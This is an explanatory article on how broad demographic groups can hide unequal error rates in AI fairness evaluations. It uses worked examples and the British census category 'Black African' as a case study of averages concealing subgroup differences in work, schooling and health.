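# What the British census category "Black African" shows about broad demographic groups in AI fairness evaluation

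## Group averages and error rates in fairness evaluation

A fairness evaluation of an AI system measures whether the system works as well for some groups of people as for others. A common form is the disaggregated evaluation, which reports the system's performance separately for each group instead of one overall figure. Outside computing, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. The practice is now routine in AI research. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes it as a reporting standard, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on speech systems, found that one figure per demographic group was the most common way to evaluate them. Outside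 research, however, *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) judged the use of fairness metrics in police face recognition to be inconsistent.

The demographic groups are often broad, meaning that each combines several distinguishable populations, or subgroups. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) note in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* that US healthcare data frequently record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". According to Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, IBM's toolkit for fairness testing codes race even more coarsely, as White and Non-White.

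Researchers have closely examined how broad the British census category "Black African" is. Aspinall and Chinouya (2008), in *Is the standardised term 'Black African' useful in demographic and health research*, found that it conceals large differences in national origin, religion and language. Lavinia Mitton and Peter Aspinall, writing for the research programme UPTAP (2011), judged such groupings "of limited usefulness" to policy makers. Fairness evaluations measure a system's errors rather than people's circumstances, so it remains an open question whether a category that combines people with very different lives also combines very different error rates, and what an evaluator should do if it does.

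### From test cases to error rates

Suppose a hospital uses a system that flags possible retinal disease in photographs of patients' eyes. An evaluator starts with test cases, which are photographs that were not used to train the system. Each one needs a true outcome, in this case a specialist's diagnosis. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that if the recorded outcomes are wrong in some unknown way, the results are meaningless, however carefully the evaluation is designed.

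Each patient also needs a group label. Patients may state their own group, a record may already contain one, or the evaluator may infer it from other information. Even in prominent cases, it can be unclear how the labels were assigned. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, using data in which the group labels came from a county sheriff's office in Florida. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) observed that these labels were nearly identical to the US census categories. One of the ProPublica reporters told them he did not know how the county had assigned the labels.

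With outcomes and labels in place, the evaluator counts errors. Say that 1,000 test cases from one group come out like this:

| | System flags the patient | System does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Patient does not have it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in the group, here 200 of 1,000 patients, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the system misses, 30 of 200, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the system flags, 40 of 800, or 5%.

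These rates have different denominators, and overall accuracy, which is 93% in the table, doesn't show either one. A system that flagged nobody would still be right about 80% of these patients while missing every sick one. Which error matters more depends on the use. Barocas and colleagues point out that if a face recognition system controls a workplace door, a false positive lets in a stranger, which harms the employer, and a false negative locks out an employee.

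Many systems produce a risk score and flag the cases above some threshold. If such a score is calibrated, the outcome occurs in about 20% of the cases given a risk of 20%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that a score can be calibrated for a population but not for the subgroups in it. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 20%, with 80 from one subgroup and 20 from another, and the disease is present in 12 of the first subgroup and 8 of the second. The score is correct for the 100 patients overall, but the true risk is 15% in the first subgroup and 40% in the second.

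All these quantities constrain one another. Let p be the base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (170 of 210 in the table, or 81%). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the relation

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

The figures in the table satisfy the equation, since 0.25 × 0.235 × 0.85 comes to 0.05. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and the false negative rate had both been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Different base rates alone can therefore produce a gap in error rates, so an evaluator who finds a gap still has to find its cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations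 of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider point that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally when the groups' data differ.

### The broad rate as a weighted average

What happens when the group in the table is itself a mixture? Number its subgroups k = 1, 2 and so on. Subgroup k has nₖ true positive cases, of which the system misses mₖ, so its false negative rate is rₖ = mₖ/nₖ. The broad group's rate, R, is all the misses divided by all the true positive cases. Write N for the sum of the nₖ, and wₖ = nₖ/N for the share that subgroup k supplies. Then

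R = Σ mₖ / N = Σ (nₖ/N)(mₖ/nₖ) = Σ wₖrₖ.

The broad group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the actual positive cases. That share can differ from the subgroup's share of people. For example, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the patients but has twice the base rate of the rest accounts for about 18% of the actual positive cases.

The same formula holds for the false positive rate, using each subgroup's share of the cases that are actually negative. It also holds for any metric that an evaluator can compute case by case and then average. Pfohl and colleagues call such metrics decomposable. The formula does not hold for AUC, a popular measure of the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, because some of those pairs contain cases from different subgroups.

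Now take an invented broad group with subgroups A, B and C, which supply 60%, 30% and 10% of its true positive cases. The system misses 5% of A's cases, 6% of B's and 24% of C's. (A real evaluation only estimates such rates, from a limited number of cases; treat these as exact.) The broad group's false negative rate is

0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 6% + 0.10 × 24% = 3.0% + 1.8% + 2.4% = 7.2%.

The system misses sick patients in C four times as often as those in the comparison group, where it misses 6%. The miss rate for the broad group as a whole is only 1.2 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. Out of every 1,000 sick patients in the broad group, the system misses 72, and 24 of those, or a third, belong to C, although C has only a tenth of the cases.

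How large such a gap looks depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Barocas and colleagues describe a system with a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people. The difference is only nine percentage points, but the error is ten times as likely for non-binary people. For C, the difference is 18 points and the ratio is four, while the ratio for the broad group is only 1.2. Neither measure shows the gap for C when calculated from the broad group's error rate, because that rate averages C's with those of the other subgroups.

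The pattern also occurs in real data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) called it hidden stratification, where larger subsets of cases dominate an aggregate measure and hide poor performance on an unidentified subset. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which need not be demographic. For race, Movva and colleagues found that coarse labels concealed meaningful differences in how well clinical risk scores worked across 26 finer groups.

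### What a broad figure can rule out

Wang and colleagues advise evaluating on as many demographic groups as are known. But no evaluation can cover every subgroup, because the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially as attributes combine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes this problem as critical for this kind of testing. When only the broad group's error rate is available, it therefore helps to know how bad a subgroup's rate could be.

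Every term in the sum Σ wₖrₖ is zero or more. One subgroup's contribution, w × r, therefore cannot exceed the total, R. Dividing by w gives r ≤ R/w, and since no rate can exceed 100%,

r ≤ min(1, R/w).

For C this ceiling is 7.2% divided by 10%, or 72%. An evaluator who knew only the broad rate and C's share could rule out a miss rate above 72% for C, but not 72% itself, which would fit the data if the system never missed anyone in A or B. Larger subgroups have lower ceilings: 12% for A and 24% for B. For a subgroup with a share of 7.2% or less, the ceiling is 100%, so the system could miss every one of its cases and still have the same broad rate. Barocas and colleagues give an example of this extreme, in which a system gets all 90 test cases from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, for an accuracy of 90%.

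Under this bound, an evaluator who has only the broad group's false negative rate would need it to be 1% or lower to be sure that no subgroup with a 10% share has a rate above 10%. Few systems would meet that requirement, and many that failed it would have equal false negative rates across subgroups. The bound is a worst case and does not estimate the likely subgroup rate.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate a model's average loss, any numerical measure of its errors, on the worst-off subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data, without defining that subpopulation in advance. The evaluator chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and fits a second model that predicts the loss from them. For a 10% share, the evaluator averages the predicted loss over the 10% of cases where it is highest, with a statistical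 correction for errors in the second model. Li, Namkoong and Xia apply this method to a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, and they suggest a share of 5% for this case, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

The simple ceiling is the extreme case of this method. If the attributes are detailed enough to identify each error individually, the worst 10% of cases contains as many errors as possible, which gives min(1, R/w) again. Coarser attributes mix errors with successes and lower the figure. In the invented example, an evaluator who has the labels A, B and C finds that the worst tenth of cases is group C, with an error rate of 24%. This is much lower than the simple ceiling of 72% and requires only one extra column of data, but it covers only populations that the labels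 can describe. A narrower population inside C could still have an error rate above 24%.

### When the composition changes

The weights in the formula reflect the mix of people in the test data, and another hospital may serve a different mix. Suppose subgroups A, B and C supply 30%, 20% and 50% of the true positive cases at a second hospital, while the system and its error rate for each subgroup stay the same.

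| Subgroup | False negative rate | Missed in the test data | Missed in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30 of 600 | 15 of 300 |
| B | 6% | 18 of 300 | 12 of 200 |
| C | 24% | 24 of 100 | 120 of 500 |
| Broad group | | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 147 of 1,000 (14.7%) |

The broad rate has doubled, to 14.7%, without any change to the system. It can also fall to 5.84%, slightly below the comparison group's 6%, if the composition is 70%, 27% and 3%, even though the system still misses C's patients four times as often as the comparison group's.

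A figure from a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that many evaluators share, may therefore not hold where people use the system. An evaluator who knows both compositions but has only the benchmark's broad rate of 7.2% can tell only that the second hospital's rate is between 3.6% and 36%. It would be 3.6% if all the misses fell in A, whose share halves, and 36% if they all fell in C, whose share grows fivefold. With the three subgroup rates, the evaluator can compute the rate of 14.7% directly and repeat the calculation for any other hospital.

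That calculation assumes that the subgroup rates hold outside the benchmark, which they may not. Barocas and colleagues describe a shop that counts its customers with a wall-mounted camera and a face detection system. A test on well-lit, front-facing photographs would be a poor guide to performance there, whatever the mix of people. The way patients were selected for a benchmark can also make its rates misleading. If most of C's patients in the benchmark came from a clinic for advanced disease, which is easier to see in a photograph, the system might miss far more than 24% of C's patients elsewhere. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when data are unrepresentative in this way, a disaggregated evaluation may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

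## What the census category "Black African" hid

### The tick-box from 1991 to 2021

The British census first asked for people's ethnic group in 1991. Before that, officials estimated the size of minority populations mostly from birthplaces. According to *50 years of collecting ethnicity data* (2019), an article on the official History of Government blog, the 1966 sample census had a category for people born in the "African Commonwealth", which included Nigeria, Uganda and Kenya. In 1981 statisticians used the birthplace of the head of each household.

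The 1991 form offered nine boxes, seven of them with fixed labels: White, Black-Caribbean, Black-African, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese. People who ticked "Black-Other" or "Any other ethnic group" could describe themselves in their own words. Most South Asians could therefore give a national origin, while Black people from Nigeria, Somalia and Zimbabwe all had the same box.

In the next two censuses, the statisticians changed the categories around that box but did not divide it. In 2001 they added a Mixed section, split White into British, Irish and other, and put "African" under the heading "Black or Black British". In 2011 they added boxes for Arabs and for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. Meanwhile, the number of people in the box grew fast. The 2001 census counted 476,000 Black Africans in England, two thirds of them migrants, and Mitton and Aspinall cite an official estimate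 of 736,600 for England and Wales six years later.

In the 2021 census, people who ticked "African" could for the first time write in a more specific background. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census in England and Wales, had considered adding a tick-box for Somalis. Some participants in its focus groups objected to a box for Somalis alone, so the ONS gave the write-in space to everyone who chose "African".

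### The case against the category

By then, researchers had been criticising the category for more than a decade. Aspinall and Chinouya searched medical databases and government reports for work on Africans in Britain. They found that the label covered people who had come from former colonies since the 1960s as well as sizeable groups of refugees and asylum seekers from many African countries. The few health figures published separately for these populations showed marked differences between them.

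It was also unclear who belonged in the category, especially among people from the Horn of Africa, which includes Somalia and Ethiopia. ONS found that, of the people who wrote in "Somali" in the 2011 census, 83% did so under "Any other Black/African/Caribbean background" and 14% under "Any other ethnic group". Hardly any of them counted towards the "African" total, and Somalis who only ticked "African" could not be identified as Somali from that answer.

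In *The utility and validity for public health of ethnicity categorisation*, Aspinall (2011) reviewed the 1991, 2001 and 2011 census questions. He called "Black African" "too broad a category to be useful" because it combined well-established communities such as Nigerians with extremely disadvantaged ones such as Somalis and Congolese. He called it a "fallacy of homogeneity" to assume that people who share a label also share their circumstances. In *Who is 'Black African' in Britain* (2011), he asked for more research on how people describe themselves before they have seen the census term.

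A broad category can still be useful. Analysts constantly use the White British category, which covers more than 44 million people. "Black African" was a problem because its average described few of the people in it. Help that officials planned around that average could miss the people who needed it most, and the average could change just because different people had arrived in the country. Aspinall's verdict therefore depends on how much the subgroups differed.

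### Work, language and school by country of birth

The fullest evidence on this comes from Mitton and Aspinall, who studied how far Black Africans had integrated into British society. They combined three sources that nobody had used for this purpose before: the Labour Force Survey, a large government household survey, for 2003 to 2010; the National Pupil Database, a set of records on schoolchildren in England, for 2008; and the 2001 census. Their case studies were Black Africans born in Nigeria, Somalia, Ghana, Zimbabwe, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the UK.

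The employment figures come from the Labour Force Surveys of 2005 to 2009 and cover people aged 16 to 59. The table omits only people who were economically inactive, meaning neither working nor looking for work.

| | Men in work | Men unemployed | Women in work | Women unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black African, born in Ghana | 82% | 7% | 60% | 10% |
| Black African, born in Nigeria | 72% | 12% | 60% | 12% |
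| Black African, born in Zimbabwe | 64% | 14% | 69% | 10% |
| Black African, born in Somalia | 34% | 32% | 14% | 12% |
| Black African, born in the UK | 69% | 6% | 49% | 14% |
| White British | 82% | 6% | 72% | 4% |

Men born in Ghana were as likely to have a job as White British men, but men born in Somalia were less than half as likely, so no single figure for Black African men could represent both groups. The ranking of the subgroups also differed between men and women. Zimbabwean women had the highest employment rate of any Black African women in the table, only three percentage points below White British women, but Zimbabwean men were well behind men from Ghana and Nigeria.

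The unemployment columns give shares of everyone in the age range, including people who were not looking for work. The figure is 12% for both women born in Somalia and women born in Nigeria, but 74% of the Somali women were economically inactive. Among those in the labour market, 46% of the Somali women were unemployed, compared with 17% of the Nigerian women.

Mitton and Aspinall give no sample sizes for their employment figures, but the subgroups in a language table from the same survey range from 288 to 541 people. If the employment samples were of similar size, chance could not explain the 48-point gap between Ghanaian and Somali men, but it might well explain the three-point gap between men born in Nigeria and men born in the UK. The survey also misses many undocumented migrants, whose number is unknown.

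The figures for Somalis could also reflect differences in age, health or English rather than anything particular to Somalis. Mitton and Aspinall checked this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others are equal. After accounting for language, health, age, work experience, religion and marital status, they still found an employment penalty for Somalis but not for other Black Africans. This is better evidence than the raw percentages that the average combined different situations, although a regression can only adjust for what the survey recorded.

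The language table shows most clearly how an average can describe nobody:

| Born in | Held back in education by language | Held back in getting or keeping work by language | People in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 14% | 17% | 376 |
| Ghana | 3% | 2% | 354 |
| Zimbabwe | under 1% | under 1% | 288 |
| Nigeria | under 1% | under 1% | 541 |

Pooling the four samples gives a figure of about 5% for difficulty finding or keeping a job, which is several times too high for three of the subgroups and less than a third of the true figure for the fourth. By a rough estimate, at least four in five of the people with this difficulty were born in Somalia. A council that had only the 5% figure might decide that Black Africans had little need for English classes. If it offered the classes anyway and wrote to all Black Africans about them, about 19 in 20 letters would go to people without this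 difficulty.

School results in 2008 followed a similar pattern. The usual measure was the share of pupils who earned grades of A* to C in at least five GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. Nigerian pupils came close to the national average, while only 34% of Somali and 28% of Congolese pupils reached that standard. But a subgroup that did well on one measure did not always do well on another. Zimbabwean adults were highly qualified, yet pupils whose first language was Shona, which is spoken in Zimbabwe, had a relatively low pass rate. An official who used adult qualifications to decide which children needed help would have missed these pupils.

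Poverty and location also varied within the category. Nigerians were no more likely than White British people to receive Income Support, a benefit for people on low incomes, whereas as many as half of Somalis and Congolese lived in the most deprived fifth of local areas. Shona speakers had spread out across England, while Somali speakers were highly clustered and lived in different parts of London from speakers of Yoruba, a Nigerian language.

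Mitton and Aspinall concluded that the subgroups needed different kinds of help. Nigerians and Zimbabweans mainly needed jobs that matched their qualifications. Somalis and Congolese needed language support and better results at school, and Mitton and Aspinall wanted these two groups to have priority when money was short. Figures for Black Africans as a whole could not have shown these different needs.

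### When migration moves the average

An average over such different subgroups is also a poor guide to change, because it shifts when the mix of subgroups shifts, as the error rate did at the second hospital. Suppose migration changed a population of Black African men from 80% Nigerian-born and 20% Somali-born to 60% and 40%. At the rates in the employment table, the share in work would fall from 64% to 57%, and an official who saw only those two figures might attribute the fall to the job market.

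These proportions are invented, and the real ones were changing. Aspinall estimated that the Black African population grew by almost 50% in six years. The newcomers included Nigerians who came to work or study, refugees from Somalia, Congo and Eritrea, and people escaping Zimbabwe's failing economy. Mitton and Aspinall expected refugees to keep coming from Somalia and Congo, and birth rates to differ between the subgroups.

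A group's average can also rise because its makeup changes. Strand reports in *Ethnic, socio-economic and sex inequalities in educational achievement at age 16* that Black African pupils in England scored higher at GCSE on average than White British pupils in 2019. That figure alone doesn't show whether the lower-scoring subgroups had caught up or the higher-scoring ones had become a larger share of the group. Results by home language help a little. Lambeth Council's *Language diversity and attainment in secondary schools in England 2017* (2021) found that Somali speakers were among the Black African pupils narrowing the gap, so at least some of the improvement took place within a subgroup that had been far behind.

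Speakers of Lingala, a Congolese language, were still among the lowest-achieving Black African pupils in the Lambeth analysis. *Diversity*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes, reports an earlier study of inner London by Feyisa Demie and Andy Hau. In 2011, 71% of Black African pupils there passed five GCSEs with good grades. The figure was 83% for speakers of Luganda, a Ugandan language, and 45% for Lingala speakers. Demie and Hau thought the overall result was so high partly because of the group's makeup, since one in five of the Black African teenagers spoke English as a first language.

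### The subgroups in the 2021 census

The write-in box made some of the subgroups visible in the census itself. ONS's *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022) reports 1.5 million people in the African category, up from 990,000 in 2011. Of these, 271,000 wrote in Nigerian, 151,000 Somali and 113,000 Ghanaian, together a little over a third of the category. The rest wrote in something else or nothing. In interviews before the census, ONS had found that some people would just write "Black African" in the box. Medway Council, in Kent, warns that the Nigerian count is probably too low for this reason.

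ONS has since published a detailed profile of Somalis. It covers the 176,645 people who gave Somali as their ethnic group, their national identity or both, a slightly larger group than the 151,000 who wrote it in under "African". The table compares ONS's figures for Somalis with its figures for the African category, which come from an article on all 19 ethnic groups in the census.

| | Somali | Whole African category | England and Wales |
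|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in social rented housing | 72.0% | 44% | 16.6% |
| Has a higher qualification (Level 4 or above) | 23.9% | 49% | 33.8% |
| Unemployed, aged 16 to 64 | 10.3% | about 9% | 4.4% |
| Reports "very good" health | 66.2% | 65% | 48.4% |

Social rented housing is let by councils and housing associations, usually below market rents. In the African category, 44% of people lived in it, a much higher share than in the general population. Among Somalis, the share was 72%. Somalis make up about a tenth of the category, so they raise its average by only three points, from about 41% to 44%. An analyst who saw only the 44% would have no reason to suspect that the share in one large community was so much higher.

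The row on qualifications is more misleading, because the share of people with higher qualifications (including degrees and some vocational certificates) was well above the national level in the African category but well below it among Somalis. More than a quarter of Somalis aged 16 and over had no qualifications, so anyone who used the 49% to plan adult education in a Somali neighbourhood would wrongly expect its residents to be unusually well qualified.

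For unemployment, though, the Black African figure is close to the Somali one. Somalis differed from the wider working-age population mainly in how many were not looking for work (47.1%, against 24.7%). Only 42.6% were employed or self-employed, against 70.9%. Whether the category is too broad therefore depends on the outcome being measured, and an analyst who checked only unemployment might have found little wrong with it.

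Overcrowding affected 58.8% of Somalis and 8.4% of the population. Medway Council reports that 23% of Nigerian-born households in England and Wales were overcrowded. The Somali and Nigerian figures are not strictly comparable, because ONS counted people and Medway counted households. Crowded households contain more people, so counting people gives a higher rate. Even so, both subgroups were far more overcrowded than the population as a whole, and by very different amounts.

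In 2008, Aspinall and Chinouya described a lack of separate figures, a problem that has since eased only in places. UK health record systems have codes for hundreds of ethnic groups, but *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (2024) notes that researchers commonly collapse them into five or six categories, partly because the finer groups contain too few people for reliable statistics. *Inequalities in all-cause mortality by ethnicity in the United Kingdom*, a 2025 systematic review, calls for detailed categories and attention to country of birth. Migrants tend to be healthier than average when they arrive, but their British-born descendants do not share this advantage.

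### Differences inside the subgroups

Groups such as "Somali" and "Nigerian" are also mixed, so substituting them for "Black African" would not fully solve the problem. Mitton and Aspinall gave the same warning about groups defined by country of birth. Their employment table includes a row for "Black African, born in the UK", which covers the children of Ghanaians, Nigerians, Somalis and everyone else, and so is as broad in origin as the census category they criticised. The 69% employment rate for men in that row could hide gaps as large as those among the migrants.

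Country of birth also misses more of a community as more of its members are born in Britain. In 2011 the council of Tower Hamlets, in east London, used birthplace to study its Somali residents because it had no better data. It found that 34% of working-age people born in Somalia were in employment, against 64% of the borough's working-age population. Those figures helped the council argue to ONS for better data, but they left out Somalis born in Britain. Across England and Wales that year, country of birth identified only 49% of the people who wrote in Somali as their ethnic group.

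A national label can also cover several populations with different results. Igbo, Edo, Yoruba and Hausa are all spoken in Nigeria. Lambeth Council found that Black African pupils who spoke Igbo, Edo or Yoruba at home did better than the national average, while Hausa speakers were among the lowest achievers. Hausa is also spoken in other countries, so the comparison is not limited to Nigerians. Still, it suggests that the good average result for Nigerian pupils in 2008, like the average for Black Africans, combined groups with different results.

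Among Somalis, the sharpest divisions in 2021 were by age and sex. According to the ONS, 40.7% of Somalis aged 30 and over had no qualifications, twice the share in the population. Among those aged 16 to 29, the figure was 9.9%, about the same as for others of that age. Of the Somalis whose main language was not English, 83.2% of men but only 68.1% of women said they spoke English well or very well. A programme that treated Somalis as a uniform group would overlook these differences, just as the category "Black African" hid differences between the groups within it.

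Age also explains why Somalis seem so healthy in the table. Two thirds reported very good health, compared with fewer than half of the population, even though Somalis had worse housing and less work. 48.2% of Somalis were under 21, compared with 24.2% of the population, and young people are usually healthy whatever their background.

The overall percentages hide the poorer health of older Somalis compared with others their age. Between the ages of 10 and 44, Somalis were slightly more likely than others to report good or very good health (94.1% against 91.0%). From the age of 60, however, 22.4% of Somalis reported bad or very bad health, against 12.0% of the population. Only 9% of all Somalis were disabled, about half the national rate of 17.5%, but among people aged 60 to 74, 36.1% of Somalis were disabled, against 26.8% nationally. A health service that relied on the overall percentages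 would expect little demand from Somalis and would be unprepared for the older ones.

Some of the employment gap has a similar source, because many young Somalis were studying. Economically inactive students made up 21.7% of Somalis aged 16 to 64, three times the share in the population. Excluding these students, 54% of Somalis and 76% of the population were in work. This narrows the gap from 28 points to 22, which is still very large. Age and study explain part of the difference in employment, whereas for health they had hidden a difference in the opposite direction.

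### What the broad category still measured

Aspinall's review describes several uses for census categories, although he called "Black African" too broad to be useful. The simplest use is as a denominator. If a hospital records 30 cases of a disease among Black African patients, it needs to know how many Black Africans live in its area to tell whether that is many or few. The census supplies that number, even for small areas. Aspinall notes that more than half of the 17 ethnicity indicators in one of the Chief Medical Officer's public health reports relied on census denominators. Because hospitals, doctors' surgeries and social services adopted the same categories, analysts could also compare records across these services and follow a population over time. Finer labels would have been less useful for this if each service had chosen its own.

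The broad category also revealed disadvantages that the subgroups had in common. In the employment table, unemployment was at least 10% among women in each of the five Black African subgroups, compared with 4% among White British women, though the average for the whole category overstates the gap for some subgroups and understates it for others. Mitton and Aspinall also found that Black Africans with degrees were less likely than White British graduates to have managerial or professional jobs. They suggest that discrimination may have pushed many Nigerians into self-employment.

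A broad category may even be the right one for studying discrimination. Aspinall points out that researchers can use census categories this way because they largely follow the ethnic differences that society perceives. An employer who turns away Black applicants may not know or care whether they are Ghanaian or Congolese. If researchers split the applicants into a dozen nationalities, each group might be too small to show a pattern that is obvious in the total.

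The category was not unusually mixed in every respect. The Education Policy Institute (2026), a research organisation, compared disadvantaged pupils with their classmates within each ethnic group in England. White British pupils repeatedly had some of the largest gaps and Black African pupils often had smaller ones, so by this measure the Black African average hides less variation than the White British one. The large differences among Black Africans were between people of different origins, languages and ages, and nobody could have predicted from the label's breadth alone which of these would matter for a given outcome.

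Even the finer analyses depended on the broad label. Many people with origins in Zimbabwe and South Africa are White, and Britain also has many Indians whose families came from Africa, so country of birth alone cannot distinguish Black Africans from these groups. The Labour Force Survey recorded both ethnic group and birthplace, which allowed Mitton and Aspinall to limit their figures for migrants from each country to people born there who were recorded as Black African.

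## When differences between people become differences in model error

The Black African average hid large differences between subgroups in work, schooling and health, but these don't necessarily mean that an AI system makes more mistakes with some subgroups than with others. For example, a system that looks for retinal disease works from photographs of eyes, so the 48-point employment gap between men born in Ghana and men born in Somalia is no direct reason to expect more missed cases among the Somali-born men.

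Similar outcomes don't guarantee similar errors either. Two subgroups might have the same rate of retinal disease, but if cataracts are more common in one, more of its photographs will be cloudy and the system may miss more of its cases.

### Three routes from people to errors

A prediction system takes inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and estimates an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. Subgroups can differ in three ways that affect its errors:

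- The outcome may be more common in one subgroup, which gives it a higher base rate.
- The inputs may differ, for example because one subgroup is older or has cloudier photographs.
- The relationship between inputs and outcome may differ, so that people with the same age and blood pressure have different risks depending on their subgroup.

These routes overlap. If x stands for a set of inputs, a subgroup's base rate is

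base rate = Σ (share of people with inputs x) × (risk of the outcome for people with inputs x),

so it can't differ between subgroups unless the inputs or the relationship differ too. It is still useful to separate them. An evaluator can compare base rates from the recorded outcomes alone, and the remedy for unusual inputs may not work for a relationship that differs.

Two subgroups can have the same error rates even when their base rates differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe label shift, in which a disease is more common in one subgroup but looks the same in both, and healthy people also look the same in both. A system that doesn't use subgroup labels then has the same false negative and false positive rates in both subgroups. In what they call presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both subgroups but looks different in each, and the error rates can differ.

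### Unequal errors from a calibrated score

Consider a risk score that takes only two values, 0.2 and 0.8, and a system that flags everyone above 0.5. The score is calibrated in two invented subgroups, D and E. Half the people in D score 0.8, but only a tenth of the people in E do. With 1,000 people in each, the results are:

| | Subgroup D | Subgroup E |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, outcome occurs | 400 | 80 |
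| Score 0.8, outcome does not occur | 100 | 20 |
| Score 0.2, outcome occurs | 100 | 180 |
| Score 0.2, outcome does not occur | 400 | 720 |
| Base rate | 50% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

The system classifies 80% of the people in each subgroup correctly, and 80% of the people it flags in each go on to have the outcome. Yet it misses 69% of the people in E who have the outcome, but only 20% of those in D. Most people in E have a low score. Each of them has only a 20% risk, but there are 900 of them, so they account for more than two thirds of E's cases. An evaluator who pooled D and E would report a false negative rate of 37%, which is far from the rate in either subgroup.

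The same base rates are also compatible with equal error rates. Suppose a different system flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome and 20% of those who won't, in both subgroups. Both error rates are then 20% in each subgroup, but 80% of the flagged people in D have the outcome, against 58% in E. Chouldechova's equation requires at least one of these measures to differ between subgroups whenever base rates differ and the system is imperfect, but the base rates alone don't determine which one.

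### Whether the gap is unfair

People in E who will have the outcome have good reason to object to a 69% chance of being missed. If the outcome is a disease, those the model misses go without treatment that similar patients in D receive. False positives can do harm too. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey of the field, cites Chouldechova's argument that unequal error rates in reoffending scores can harm one group when a higher predicted risk leads to a stricter penalty.

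The system does, however, treat people with the same risk the same way, and it would have to stop doing so to equalize error rates. To reduce E's false negative rate to 20%, it would have to flag about 640 of the 900 people in E who score 0.2, while still not flagging people in D with the same score. That would find 128 more true cases but wrongly flag 512 more people, raising E's false positive rate from 2.7% to 72%.

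Error rates are also a poor test for discrimination. As the COMPAS figures illustrated, a higher base rate can by itself raise a group's false positive rate, so a high rate doesn't prove that decision makers hold the group to a lower threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate depends on everyone in the group, including people whose risk is nowhere near the threshold. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* gives an example in which police lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people, whom the score then classifies as low risk. In subgroup D, adding 500 such people would halve the rate to 10%, but the same 100 people would still be wrongly flagged.

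The gap between D and E follows from the metric and the distribution of risk, so it doesn't show that the system applies a different standard to E. But calibration doesn't prove that the system is fair, either. One more blood test might show that many of the 900 people in E with a score of 0.2 are at high risk. If developers had chosen inputs that separate the sick from the healthy well in D but poorly in E, the score could still be calibrated and the table could look the same.

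An evaluator can check whether the gap comes from the different mix of people in each subgroup or from the score itself. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluations, which give more weight to some cases so that the subgroups have the same mix of inputs or scores. If the evaluator reweights E so that half its people score 0.8, both of its error rates become 20% and the gap disappears. If a gap remained, people with the same score would have different risks in the two subgroups, and the score would need correcting.

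### Equal base rates and unequal errors

In an invented subgroup F, half the people score 0.6 and half score 0.4. As in D, the score is calibrated and the base rate is 50%. But the system misses 40% of the positive cases in F and wrongly flags 40% of the negative ones, twice the rates in D, because F's scores are all close to the threshold. An official who compared only the two base rates would have no reason to look further.

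Differences of this kind can also make a system look better than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* tested two opioid prediction models. Both had a higher AUC among Black patients than among White patients, though the difference was statistically significant for only one model. The Black patients varied more in their predicted risk, illnesses and social disadvantage, and a model can rank patients more easily when their risks differ widely. Among White patients selected to resemble the Black patients, the AUC was about as high as among the Black patients, so most of the apparent advantage came from the mix of patients.

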